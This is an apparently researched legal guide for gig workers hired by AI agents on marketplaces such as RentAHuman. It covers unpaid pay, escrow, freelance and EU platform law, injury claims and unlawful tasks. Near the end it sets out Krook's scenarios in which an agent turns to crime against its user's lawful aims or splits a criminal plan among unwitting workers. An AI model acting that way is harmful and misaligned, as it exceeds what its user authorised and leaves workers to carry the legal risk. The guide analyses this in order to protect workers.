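If the marketplace or payment company has the hirer's name and won't give it to the worker, a court can order it to. In the United States, she can sue an unnamed defendant, usually called "John Doe", and ask the court to let her subpoena the company for his name. New York also lets a person ask for disclosure before suing, if she can show that she has a real claim and needs the information to bring it.

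Courts don't grant these requests automatically, because people can have good reasons to stay anonymous. The federal appeals court that covers New York set out a widely used test in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a music piracy case. The judge considers how concrete the claim is, how specific the request is, whether the plaintiff could get the information another way, how much the plaintiff needs it, and how much privacy the user could expect.

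A worker with saved listings, time-stamped photographs and a letter that the marketplace ignored would do fairly well on all of these. An operator who hired someone and didn't pay has a weaker claim to anonymity than a person criticising the government.

The cost makes this difficult. In New York's Supreme Court (an ordinary trial court, despite its name), filing costs $210 and having a judge assigned costs another $95. The worker would pay $305 in fees to pursue $360, although people with low incomes can apply for a waiver. If the marketplace is in California, the worker also needs a California court to issue a matching subpoena. A lawyer who spent ten hours on all this at $300 an hour would charge $3,000, more than eight times what the worker in this hypothetical example is owed.

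New York City's small claims court would charge her only $15, but she needs the defendant's name and address to file there.

England has a similar remedy, the *Norwich Pharmacal order*. Norwich Pharmacal owned the patent on a chemical that other firms were importing without a licence. The company didn't know who the importers were, but customs did, and in 1973 the House of Lords ordered customs to name them. An applicant must show that someone has arguably wronged her, that she needs the information to take action, and that the party holding it was mixed up in the wrongdoing, even innocently.

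A court can order an online marketplace to identify its users. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court upheld an order that made the ticket site Viagogo identify people who had resold rugby tickets against the Rugby Football Union's rules. The court also held that such an order must be proportionate, which could make one hard to get for a very small claim.

Even an applicant who wins normally pays the other side's reasonable costs as well as her own, because the company holding the name may have done nothing wrong. An uncontested application is still likely to cost several thousand pounds. If the marketplace is abroad, the applicant also needs the court's permission to serve the papers there.

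In either country, the company might hand over only a throwaway email address, and the worker would have to start again with the email provider. So her lawyer should ask for both payment records and registration details in the first application.

For a worker who is owed a few hundred dollars, a court order makes financial sense only if the same account has cheated many people, who can share the cost of a single order, or if she also has a serious injury. A claim for a badly broken ankle could be worth many times $360, and American injury lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, so the injury claim could pay for a search that the unpaid wages would not cover.

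### Laws that already make an employer give its name

An ordinary employee rarely has to investigate who hired her, because the law often requires her employer to tell her. In the European Union, Directive 2019/1152 on transparent and predictable working conditions requires an employer to tell each worker in writing who the parties to the employment relationship are, by the seventh calendar day after work starts. That is soon enough for a permanent job, but a worker hired for a ten-minute errand would finish long before the deadline.

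New York requires employers to give each new employee a written notice with the employer's legal name, any other names it trades under, its address and its telephone number. An employee who doesn't receive the notice within ten business days of being hired can claim $50 for each working day without it, up to $5,000. California's notice is similar but must also name the employer's workers' compensation insurer, so an employee injured at work knows where to send the medical bills. Andon Labs, whose agent Luna chose the staff for its San Francisco shop, is subject to the California rule like any other employer in the state.

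These laws protect employees. The EU directive applies to people with an employment contract or relationship, as each member state defines it, and leaves out the genuinely self-employed. Member states may also exclude jobs that average three hours a week or less, but not on-demand work where the employer guarantees no hours in advance. New York and California leave out independent contractors, and California also excludes government employees and most staff who are exempt from overtime pay.

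A marketplace's terms will usually classify someone who picks up single tasks as a contractor. A court can still treat the worker as an employee if the facts look like employment, but she would have to find the operator before she could argue this against him. New York's separate law on freelance contracts covers contractors, but it mainly helps them get paid.

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, may help some of them. It creates a legal presumption of employment where a digital platform directs and controls the work. The presumed employer is the platform, which the worker can already name, so a worker who benefits might still never learn who ran the agent.

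## Claiming unpaid money

A worker can start a pay claim with the marketplace without knowing who hired her. She only has to identify the requester's account to show that the requester accepted her, that she did the work, and that the marketplace is holding money for it. She needs the name of a responsible party once she goes outside the marketplace to a government agency or a court. For a $25 task, finding that name will usually cost more than she is owed, so most workers will be able to recover their pay only through the marketplace.

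### Proving that somebody hired her

On most task sites, people apply to a listing, and the contract begins when the requester accepts an applicant. According to the setup instructions on Pkg Stats, RentAHuman emails applicants when a requester accepts or rejects them. A worker should keep the acceptance email. The site sends each person at most one notification every four hours, so she should also take a screenshot of the accepted application in case the email never comes.

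Messages can prove acceptance too. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that when the reporter Reece Rogers put off delivering flowers for the agent called Adi, the agent wrote to him as often as every 30 minutes to ask whether they had arrived. If he had delivered the flowers and received nothing, those messages would have been excellent evidence that the requester considered him hired. In the invented case, the six payments that arrived are similar evidence, because they show that both sides treated these tasks as paid work.

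A worker whom nobody accepted for a task has two weaker arguments for payment. The first is that the requester promised money to anyone who did the task, as someone does by putting up a reward poster for a lost dog. "Follow this page, send a screenshot, get $1" can be read as that kind of promise, but "apply and we will choose ten people" can't. The second is that a requester who asked for work, received it and used it owes a reasonable price for it even without a contract, which American lawyers call *quantum meruit*. Neither argument is worth making over $1, but either might be over a $90 set of photographs.

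Some RentAHuman listings make acceptance harder to prove. For certain photo, video and document tasks, the requester can have people upload their files immediately instead of applying, so the worker hands over the finished work before anyone has agreed to hire her. She should do this only if the listing plainly states that every upload meeting its conditions earns the fee.

None of this requires the operator's name.

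### Listings marked "completed" with nobody hired

Mehta and Deshkumar use the term *engage-then-ghost* for what happened when one of them followed an Instagram page and never heard back. The applicant does what the requester wants before being accepted, and the requester never accepts her, so no duty to pay arises.

The two researchers suspect this is common. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in their February sample, 35 showed no filled places, meaning the requester had closed the task as done although the site had no record that anyone was hired for it. They conclude that requesters are exploiting the gap widely and systematically.

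The number is suspicious, and a broken counter probably doesn't explain it, because listings marked "assigned" did show filled places. But it doesn't prove that anyone worked unpaid. A requester who found nobody suitable, or who was only trying out the site in its first week, might also have closed the listing by marking it "completed". And many tasks, such as collecting a parcel, can't be done at the application stage.

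Most applicants were never going to be hired. The paper gives two different totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953, and puts the share of places filled at 0.8%. The researchers could not see private messages or payments, so they could not tell an honest requester who hired nobody from a dishonest one who took the work and left without paying. The only person they can confirm went unpaid is one of the researchers. RentAHuman could find out what happened by checking whether applicants to those 35 listings had sent in finished work.

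Mehta and Deshkumar want the marketplace to lock the escrow once people have applied, so that a requester can't close a task without either paying or formally rejecting the applicants. Each applicant would then have a record of what happened, but a requester could still collect 500 follows and reject everybody. A ban on listings that ask for the work itself as part of the application would be more direct. Workers can also refuse such requests and send samples of old work instead.

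### Rogers's two days

Rogers earned nothing in two days, but no requester withheld money for a job he had finished. People still sometimes describe his experience as a case of an AI not paying.

He offered himself at $20 an hour and then at $5, but no agent wrote to him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and got no reply. He decided against a flower delivery when it turned out to be marketing. The last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each, and he took a cab to collect them. The Decoder reports that the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, then told him the flyers weren't ready and to come back that afternoon.

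The worker could have tried to claim only his cab fare. If a contract existed, a requester who fails to supply the materials may owe the worker for wasted expenses. But this requester would have replied that the job was still open a few hours later, and few people would go to court over a job that paid 50 cents a flyer. A worker who has to travel should get the requester to agree in writing who pays for the trip if the job isn't ready.

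### Proving that she did the work

The worker has to compare what she sent with what the listing required. Of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's sample, 551 required more than one kind of evidence. Besides the photographs and identity proof that an earlier section described, 26.6% required video and 24.4% required the worker to sign in to or post from her own account. About one in ten required proof of location, and about as many required financial proof such as a receipt. The 438 most demanding listings had 154 different combinations of requirements.

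YeckehZaare counted what requesters advertised and has no data on who got paid, but every extra requirement is one more thing an agent can find missing. If a requirement made the worker buy something, she has lost that money as well as her fee and should claim both. In 19.4% of the listings, the requester wanted work, availability or evidence on several occasions, so the two sides can disagree about when the job was finished and when payment was due.

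There is only weak evidence that agents demand more proof than people do. Listings with an agent or bot label included requests for photographs more often (56.9% against 35.1%), but they came from only 20 display names, and YeckehZaare doesn't treat any of the differences as confirmed.

Disputes are easier to resolve when the job's conditions are exact. In an example in RentAHuman's setup instructions, a requester orders ten product photographs of at least 3,000 by 3,000 pixels on a white background. In the matching example of a dispute, the complaint is that the photographs were 800 by 800, which anyone can check in a few seconds. "Clear photographs of the equipment" is much more open to argument, so a worker who sees wording like that should ask the agent, before she starts, what would make it reject a picture. She should also send the original files, since messaging apps often shrink photographs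 and remove the location data that the agent may check.

Suppose the agent in the invented case rejected the last four sets of photographs because the serial numbers were out of focus. If the listings never mentioned serial numbers and the agent had paid for six similar sets, the woman has a good answer to the rejection, and she can give it without knowing whose agent it was.

### When escrow protects her

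If the money is already in escrow, the marketplace can pay the worker even if nobody finds the operator. No other remedy for unpaid work has this advantage, but on RentAHuman the money isn't always in escrow.

| Situation | What escrow does for the worker |
| --- | --- |
| A standard account hires her personally and deposits the money first | Protects her well; in the site's own example, the money goes to her two days after the deadline if the requester does nothing |
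| The requester opens a dispute | Keeps the money out of the requester's hands, but she gets nothing until an administrator decides |
| An enterprise account hires her directly | Nothing, because these accounts pay only after confirming completion |
| She sent in work but nobody accepted her | Probably nothing, because nobody has agreed to pay her |
| She agreed to take payment outside the site | Nothing |

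Automatic release matters more when the requester is an agent, because the software can crash, or its operator can lose interest and switch it off without thinking about the tasks it has started. The worker still gets paid if the money is released automatically, but she may never be paid if someone has to approve the work first. The instructions mention the two-day release only in an example of hiring a particular person, so it may not apply to a worker who answered an open listing. Before starting, she can ask the marketplace whether the money for her task is already in escrow and what happens to it if the requester stops responding.

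### Asking the marketplace to decide

An agent that rejects the photographs can open a dispute with a single command, which stops the automatic release of payment and sends the matter to an administrator. The instructions for doing this are written for agents, so they don't settle what a worker can do. As of early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page gives no procedure for a worker who thinks the requester was wrong.

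She should write to the company anyway, and quickly, while the money may still be in escrow, but first she should check that the payout hasn't failed. The lawyer writing in JURIST points out that ordinary card and bank systems shut out many people in sanctioned countries or countries with weak banks, so a worker's money can fail to arrive even though the requester approved the job. If the requester rejected the work, she should quote the listing's conditions, attach the original files and ask for a person to review them.

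Other marketplaces have put something like this in writing. Under the terms of KlawWorker, a small site where AI agents post jobs, a worker whose submission an agent rejects may ask the site's staff to review it. The staff can release the money, return it to escrow or split it. The clause isn't evidence that staff have ever reviewed a submission, but it's the right clause to have, and workers can use it without knowing who operates the agent.

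Amazon Mechanical Turk has dealt with rejected work for much longer, and its rule favours the requester. A requester who isn't reasonably satisfied can reject the work, pay nothing and keep what the worker submitted. Amazon generally doesn't intervene in these disputes. The worker has one protection, which is that the system automatically approves the work if the requester does nothing within a period the requester chooses, up to 30 days.

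Workers and their supporters responded by rating the requesters. Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the review site began in 2008 as a class project to draw attention to how little accountability requesters had on Mechanical Turk. Its founders couldn't understand why Amazon hadn't built a reputation system like eBay's. Turkopticon has no connection with Amazon, and in April 2024 it was still asking for donations to keep its worker-run reviews going. Its reviews can warn workers about a requester who rejects good work, but Turkopticon can't make the requester pay for work already rejected.

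A review site also needs a stable identifier to attach reviews to. Requesters on RentAHuman can change their display names, so reviews under those names would be nearly useless. Reviews under the identifier that the company's servers assign would be better, though a determined requester could get a new identifier too.

In Germany in 2017, eight crowdwork platforms, their trade association and the union IG Metall set up an ombuds office for disputes between platforms and workers. It has a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from each side, and it tries to get the parties to settle before it makes a decision. One of the platforms was Streetspotr, an app that paid people small sums to photograph things in shops, which is very similar to the work on RentAHuman. The office received only a few dozen complaints in its first years, perhaps because the platforms behaved well or because few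 workers had heard of it. It covers only platforms that signed the industry's code of conduct, and a worker would have to check that it still takes cases. Her complaint would be about the platform, so again she would not need the operator's name.

### Writing to the operator

If the marketplace refuses to help, the worker should write to the operator to demand the money before taking further action. The letter should list each task with its date and price, give the amount still unpaid, set a deadline (two weeks is common) and include the evidence. She needs the operator's name and address to send it.

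Without them, she can post the demand in the marketplace's message thread, but perhaps only the agent will read it. She can ask the agent to pass it on to the person or company it works for. Asking is still worthwhile because she can later show a court that she tried, and an operator who checks the messages can't say that nobody told him.

The agent may also answer with an offer, say $200 now to settle the $360. Accepting is risky because a court may treat the settlement as final. Where New York's freelance law applies, a hirer can't make a worker who has started the job accept less than the agreed amount as a condition of being paid on time. An agent told to keep costs down might break that rule without its operator having thought of it.

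### New York's freelance law

New York State's Freelance Isn't Free Act has protected freelancers against nonpayment since 28 August 2024. It covers independent contractors except those in a few occupations, such as law and medicine, and those working for governments. The hirer must pay by the date in the contract or, if there is no date, within 30 days after the freelancer finishes. A worker who wins a late-payment case can recover twice what the hirer owes plus her lawyer's fees.

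The state law applies only if the work is worth at least $800. But a worker can add up everything she has done for the same hiring party over the previous 120 days, so a series of small errands can qualify.

In the invented case, the woman did ten tasks at $90 each in 60 days, well within the 120-day period. Whether she qualifies depends on who was behind the two display names.

| | One hiring party behind both names | A different hiring party behind each name |
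| --- | --- | --- |
| Total for the threshold | $900 | $450 each |
| Reaches $800? | Yes | No |
| Most she can claim for the four unpaid tasks | $720, plus lawyer's fees | $360, as an ordinary debt |

Even with a single hiring party, she might not get the whole $720. Her running total didn't pass $800 until the ninth task, which brought it to $810. The operator could argue that the law didn't cover the seventh and eighth tasks when she did them, so only the pay for the last two should be doubled, giving her $540. She could reply that once the total qualifies, every overdue task in it does too. The law's wording allows both readings.

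A single agent posted all ten tasks, but this doesn't quite prove that a single party hired her. A freelance programmer could be running one agent for two clients. Or one operator could own two companies and use a different company for each name, and a court would ordinarily treat those companies as separate parties. If she finds that both names share an account, she has strong evidence for the $900 total, and the operator will have to explain why it should be split.

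The possibility of recovering legal fees might persuade a lawyer to take on a $360 claim, but the lawyer won't know whether the law applies until someone has identified the hirer, and that search is the expensive part.

She could also have used the law to avoid the search. Once the work reaches the $800 threshold, the hirer must put the contract in writing and include both sides' names and mailing addresses. If the hirer doesn't, she can claim $250, but only if she asked for a written contract before the work began. Since she can't know in advance which task will bring the total to $800, she should send a short message before each one: "Please send me a written contract with your legal name and address."

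New York City's own law, from 2017, sets an $800 minimum for the duty to put the contract in writing, but no minimum for its rules on late payment. If the woman's contracts fall under this law, she can seek double damages even if two separate parties hired her, though she will still need to know who they are.

In Illinois the threshold is $500, which $900 meets but $450 doesn't, so the woman would face the same problem as under New York's state law. California's threshold is $250, so the $450 under each name would meet it separately. But California's law covers only certain professional services. Photography is one of them, though a hirer would surely dispute that taking phone pictures in a warehouse counts.

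### Agencies and small claims courts

A labour agency can help only if it has a person or company to contact, and the name "AnalogLabor" doesn't identify one. New York's Department of Labor handles wage claims from employees. Contractors can complain to the state's attorney general or, in New York City, to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The city department sends the hirer a notice, and the hirer has 20 days to answer. The department can't order the hirer to pay, but if the hirer doesn't answer, a court will presume that the worker's complaint is true unless the hirer proves otherwise.

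Small claims court is the last step, and it also requires the defendant's name and address. In New York City, a worker can claim up to $10,000 there without a lawyer, but the defendant must live, work or have a place of business in the city. A worker couldn't sue an operator in Texas there, even if the job was at a warehouse in Brooklyn. She would have to use another court, probably with more paperwork and higher fees.

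In the European Union, a worker can use the European Small Claims Procedure when the hirer is in another member state. It handles claims up to €5,000, mostly in writing and on standard forms, and covers every member state except Denmark. A photographer in Lisbon could use it against an operator in Vienna, but she must name the operator on the form.

If the operator doesn't come to court, the worker will often win a judgment by default, but she still has to find a bank account or other property to collect from. The payment records she saved may help, as they can show which bank or card company the operator used.

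Suing the marketplace is simpler, since she already knows who that is. The marketplace will almost certainly deny in its terms that it owes her anything for the requester's tasks. Whether a court would accept that is a question of liability, which a later section covers.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

European law now puts some duties directly on the marketplace. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to change their national laws. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so a company in San Francisco can be covered when it sends someone to photograph a shop in Tallinn.

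To count as a digital labour platform under the directive, a service must organise paid work by individuals, at a customer's request and at least partly online, and must use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A noticeboard that only displays advertisements doesn't qualify. RentAHuman also handles applications and holds the payment in escrow, but it could argue that the requesters, not the company, organise the work. No court has yet ruled on a marketplace of this kind.

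If the directive does apply, several of its rights cover self-employed people as well as employees. The platform must provide a human contact whom a worker can ask to discuss and explain an automated decision. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to refuse payment for work she has done, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a proper written answer. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* also describes human review and the power to contest decisions as central to the new rules.

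These rights are much better than those a worker on RentAHuman has in most places, and she can use all of them without knowing who the operator is. But the directive was written with companies like Uber in mind, where the platform's own software decides what to pay. On a marketplace for agents, the requester's software may reject the photographs. The marketplace could argue that this was the customer's decision, so it has no reasons to give. The worker could answer that the marketplace controls the money and built the system the agent used to reject her. If courts accept the marketplace's argument, the directive will do little for people hired by agents.

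The directive also requires platforms to let workers contact each other privately. Workers cheated through the same account could use this to find one another and share the cost of identifying the operator.

The directive's presumption of employment could help more, because a platform that directs and controls the work has to prove that the worker is not its employee. An employee could claim her wages from the platform itself, along with any minimum wage and holiday pay she is due. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that for people already working through a platform on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly treat roughly a fifth of their EU workers as self-employed. On that estimate, most platform workers would remain self-employed and would have to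 rely on the rights to reasons and review.

For now, the biggest problem is that most governments missed the deadline. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which draws on a count by the news site EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, lists the same countries except Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

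A worker in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds only governments until they turn it into national law. The Commission can take those governments to court, but workers don't receive any of the resulting fines. In 2025, for example, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a separate directive on whistleblowers.

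The person who walked in circles in front of Porto's city hall for €9 did the job in October, before the deadline, and Portugal isn't one of the four countries that met it. If someone takes the same job in Milan now and an agent rejects their video, they can ask the marketplace for written reasons under Italian law. The marketplace may reply that it isn't a digital labour platform, or that its customer was responsible for the rejection, and the worker is unlikely to go to court over €9 to dispute either claim.

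## Reporting injury, danger or an unlawful task

A worker who is injured, given a dangerous instruction or offered a job that looks criminal should stop work, get help, save the record and report what happened, in that order. These problems can't wait, unlike a pay claim, which can wait a week while she gathers evidence. The first person she tells should usually be someone other than whoever hired her.

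| What happened | Whom to tell first | Can they act without the hirer's name? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She gets hurt | A doctor, then whoever runs the place where it happened | Yes for treatment, no for workers' compensation |
| The site is dangerous | Emergency services if anyone is at immediate risk, then the safety regulator | Often, if she can say where the danger is |
| The requester threatens or harasses her | The marketplace, and the police if there is a threat | Yes |
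| The task may serve a crime | The police | Yes |

### The broken ankle

A month after RentAHuman launched, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeals court, asked in *AI is hiring* who employs a person who breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI agent. The woman in the invented case has the same accident on her tenth task.

She should stop at once, even if the photographs are unfinished, and call for help. She should tell hospital staff where she fell and that she was working, because their notes will be the earliest independent account of the accident. American emergency departments must generally examine and stabilise her whether or not she can pay, though they will bill her.

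If she can, she should photograph the floor, the lighting and whatever she tripped on before she leaves, and take the names of anyone who saw the fall. She should also ask the warehouse for a copy of any accident report. The equipment photographs she had already taken also show that she was there and working at that hour.

Next she should tell the warehouse, the marketplace and the requester. The message to the requester can be short: "I broke my ankle at this address on this date while doing your task. Please pass this to the person or company you work for, and to their insurer." In New York, an employee normally has 30 days to give her employer written notice of an injury. It's unclear whether a message that only an agent reads counts as notice to its operator, but there is no harm in sending one.

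An injured employee usually turns next to workers' compensation, which is insurance that employers must buy. It pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, and the employee doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

The worker and the employer each fill in half of California's claim form, according to the California Division of Workers' Compensation's *How to file a claim with the Uninsured Employers Benefits Trust Fund* (2018). The worker enters her own details, the place of the accident and the part of the body she injured. She then gives the form to her employer, who has one working day to add its name, address, insurer and policy number. Within the same time, the employer or its claims administrator must authorise up to $10,000 of treatment while they decide on the claim. A worker who doesn't know who her employer is can complete her half but has nobody to give the form to.

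She could go to the state's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board instead. Its application form requires the employer's name, but she can leave out the insurer's if she doesn't know it. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the board has no power to decide her benefits until she has found the employer's exact legal name and notified the employer of the claim. A free website shows whether a Californian employer had insurance on a particular date, but she can use it only if she can already identify the employer.

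In New York, where the hypothetical worker lives, the claim goes to the state's Workers' Compensation Board, so she can file it, with the task listing attached, while she is still looking for the operator. She has two years to file. But the New York form also has a space for the employer's name and address, and the board can't make an insurer pay until it knows which employer the insurer covers.

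Even if the worker knows the hirer's name, she might not qualify for workers' compensation, which covers employees and usually excludes independent contractors. The marketplace's terms don't determine which she is. In California, she counts as an employee unless the hirer proves that she works free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an established trade of her own. Someone who accepts $90 through an app to photograph a warehouse may not have an established photography business. New York weighs several factors, including how closely the hirer directs the work, so an agent's detailed instructions could help show that she is an employee.

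All of these tests compare her with a particular hirer. Nobody can say whether photographing warehouses is outside the hirer's usual business without knowing what that business is.

A contractor can instead sue anyone whose carelessness caused the fall. In New York she generally has three years to sue, and she can use that time to search for the operator. The hypothetical worker now has medical records, photographs and a claim form with one box still empty. The only possible defendant whose address she knows is the company that runs the warehouse.

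### Reporting a dangerous site

A safety complaint is easier to make than a compensation claim, because the worker can identify the place even if she can't identify who hired her. In the United States the complaint goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or, in some states, to a state agency that does the same job. Federal OSHA covers private workplaces in New York. OSHA's *Workers' Rights* (2024) says the safety law doesn't protect the self-employed, but adds that anyone who knows of a hazard may report it and that OSHA will investigate.

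OSHA's complaint form, *Notice of Alleged Safety or Health Hazards*, has spaces for the establishment's name, the site address, a management official and the type of business. The invented worker can fill in all of them with the warehouse's details. However, the Labor Department's checklist, *Filing a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, includes the employer's name and address among the things to gather first.

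OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* tells staff to try to get the employer's name from a caller, but gives no rule for a caller who doesn't know it. The outcome then probably depends on how OSHA handles the complaint. For many complaints it conducts an inquiry, in which it contacts the employer and asks for an answer within five working days, so it needs someone to contact. An inspection involves a visit, so the address matters more.

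A signed complaint from a current employee, or from someone representing employees, normally leads to an inspection if OSHA finds reasonable grounds for it. A contractor can't make that kind of complaint for herself. But OSHA may also inspect on information from anybody if it points to a violation that could seriously harm employees. So she should describe both her accident and the danger to the warehouse's own staff, including how many of them work near the hazard and whether there have been near misses.

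If she doesn't know the operator's name, writing "unknown, hired through this marketplace by this account" is safer than guessing and more useful to an investigator. An honest mistake is not a crime, but a knowingly false statement in a complaint can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison. She should also report soon, because OSHA can issue citations only for violations that exist now or existed in the past six months.

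OSHA can fine the warehouse and make it repair the floor, but it won't pay her medical bills.

Britain has a rule that suits agent hiring better. Regulations from 2013 require certain work injuries, including a broken ankle, to be reported to the safety authorities, usually the Health and Safety Executive. If the injured person is self-employed and working on someone else's premises, whoever controls the premises has to make the report. If the invented accident had happened in Leeds, the company running the warehouse would have had to report it even if it didn't know who had hired her. She couldn't file that report herself, but she could tell the warehouse about the accident and raise a concern with the regulator online. The rule would give her an official record but no money, and it is much less help to someone who falls on a public pavement.

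### Dangerous or harassing instructions

An instruction can be dangerous even when the site is safe. If an agent tells a worker to stand in a busy road for a better photograph, a safety inspector has no workplace to visit and no known employer to question, so the worker's best protection is to refuse.

Refusing is riskier for a contractor than for an employee. If an employer punishes an employee for refusing an imminently dangerous job, she can complain to OSHA within 30 days, but a contractor who gets a bad rating for the same refusal can only ask the marketplace to remove it.

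Mixon also asks who authorised the entry when an agent sends a stranger into an occupied apartment. The worker should ask the occupier for permission rather than treat the agent's message as permission. She should leave if nobody answers or the occupier objects, because she is the one the occupier will find if she goes in anyway.

A worker who receives harassing messages should take screenshots, block the account and report it to the marketplace. She should call the police if a message contains a threat or shows that the sender knows where she lives. An agent can keep sending messages for as long as someone leaves it running, as Rogers found, but a prosecutor would ordinarily still need to show that a person intended the messages or knew about them.

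Employees in the United States can report harassment based on race, sex or another protected characteristic to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its rules ask for the name of the accused party "if known", so a missing name doesn't automatically defeat the complaint. But the complaint must be precise enough to identify the parties, and the name "AnalogLabor" may not be enough to do that. The commission doesn't cover independent contractors.

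### When a task may serve a crime

If a worker suspects that a job is part of a crime, she should stop and report it to the police, who regularly take reports about unidentified suspects. She should give them the account identifier, the task address, the payment references and the messages. In the United States, she can also report online fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, even if she can identify the other party only by an email address or a crypto wallet.

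She shouldn't keep working to collect evidence, or warn the requester that she is going to the police. If she is holding a parcel or money, she should ask the police what to do with it rather than forward it or throw it away. Deleting the messages would be a serious mistake, because they may be her best proof that she didn't know. If she has already done part of the job, she should speak to a lawyer before giving a detailed statement, since the police may see her as a suspect as well as a witness.

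Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. Someone who does the act without knowing the facts that make it criminal usually lacks that state of mind. English law calls such a person an *innocent agent* and treats whoever used them as the perpetrator. (This "agent" is a human being, not software.) *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the doctrine with an old English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.

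A worker may have a defence if she didn't know the facts of what she was doing, but not if she only didn't know that it was illegal. If she attends a job interview under someone else's name, she knows the facts, so it won't help her to say she didn't know it was fraud. She is in a much better position if she photographs a building without knowing that anyone plans to burgle it. In English law, an accessory, meaning someone who helps another person commit an offence, must know at least the essential facts of that offence.

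### When ignorance stops being a defence

Not knowing that a task is unlawful protects a worker less if she chose not to find out. Krook warns that a "don't ask questions" attitude might count as the guilty state of mind. The US Supreme Court described this *wilful blindness* in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough.

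A worker can also lose the defence that she didn't know about the crime partway through a job. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if she knew about it in time to do something, such as walk away. So a worker who realises after three errands that they are part of a crime is in a far worse position if she does a fourth.

Some offences require less than knowledge. In New York, a person can be guilty of criminal facilitation if she believes she is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and her help in fact aids a felony. Strong suspicion might therefore be enough, even if nobody told her the plan.

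Krook's account of English law needs two corrections. He relies on a 1985 case under which someone who joined in one crime could be guilty of a further one merely because he had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. Krook applies the old rule to users of AI, but the change protects workers too. He also writes that workers who helped are immune if the user never goes through with the crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, however, someone who helps in the belief that a crime will be committed can be guilty even if it never happens.

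Much will depend on the messages. A worker who asked what the photographs were for and got a believable answer has good evidence that she made an honest mistake. Pay far above the going rate, or a request to keep the job secret, would count against her.

### "The AI Criminal Mastermind"

Krook argues more broadly, using five scenarios, that an AI agent can divide a criminal plan among people who each see only a harmless part, and that courts may then find nobody guilty. The agent can't be prosecuted, the workers may not know about the plan, and the person who started the agent may not have intended a crime.

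| Scenario | Who might be guilty, on Krook's analysis |
| --- | --- |
| The user wants something lawful and the agent turns to crime | A worker who knew |
| The user wants the crime | The user, any worker who knew, possibly the developer |
| Nobody can identify the user | A worker who knew; probably not the developer |
| Several users direct one agent | Each user according to what he knew or intended, and any worker who knew |
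| Agents direct other agents | A user who intended the crime, and any worker who knew |

Krook considers four parties in each scenario (user, agent, developer and worker), which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reported the same tally.

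The numbers make the gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability belong to the agent, which can't be guilty of anything under current law, so they would remain even if the law dealt well with people. The 20 outcomes aren't equally likely either, and nobody knows how often any of the scenarios occurs. Krook does show that a worker's guilt depends on what she knew in all five scenarios. He adds that where the user is unknown, the worker may be the only human the police can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold her responsible. This situation closely fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

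Krook's proposed changes to the law include offences for people who deliberately bypass an AI model's safeguards, and *strict liability*, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for developers whose products create risks to society as a whole. He rejects punishing the agents, because a user could start another one. He also wants strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. He suggests courts may come to expect workers to check what an agent asks of them.

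Strict liability seems reasonable for users, who choose to give an agent money and the means to hire, but it is much harder to defend for workers. Krook wants to deter crime, but workers who can't see a plan can only avoid joining it by giving up this kind of work altogether. A duty to ask obvious questions would be fairer, provided that a worker who gets a plausible answer can rely on it.

### What the marketplace, operator and developer can do

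A worker should also report the harm to the companies involved, though none of these reports replaces a call to the police or a formal claim.

The marketplace can take down the listing, suspend the account, freeze money in escrow and warn other workers who accepted tasks from the same requester. A police reference number will strengthen her request to keep the account's records, since a company that knows of an investigation has a strong reason not to delete anything. The marketplace can't order the operator to compensate her, and a suspended operator may come back under a new account. Help Net Security asked RentAHuman to comment on Krook's paper but had no answer by the time it published its article.

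The operator can stop the agent, correct its instructions and notify an insurer, provided that her message gets past the agent to him.

The AI model's developer may be easier to find than the agent's operator. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept reports of misuse from the public, though an account called "Claude" may not be using Anthropic's model. If the developer can match a report to a customer, it can suspend the account, keep the logs and answer a lawful request from the police. To find the customer, it will need searchable details, such as the exact wording of a message and the time it arrived. The worker should report within days, because developers often delete business customers' logs after a month or less.

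The developer probably won't tell her who the customer is. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, the developer has no customer account to suspend and no logs. Her own copies of the messages may then be the only record. Krook notes that an agent's messages to a worker could show whether it was following its user's instructions.

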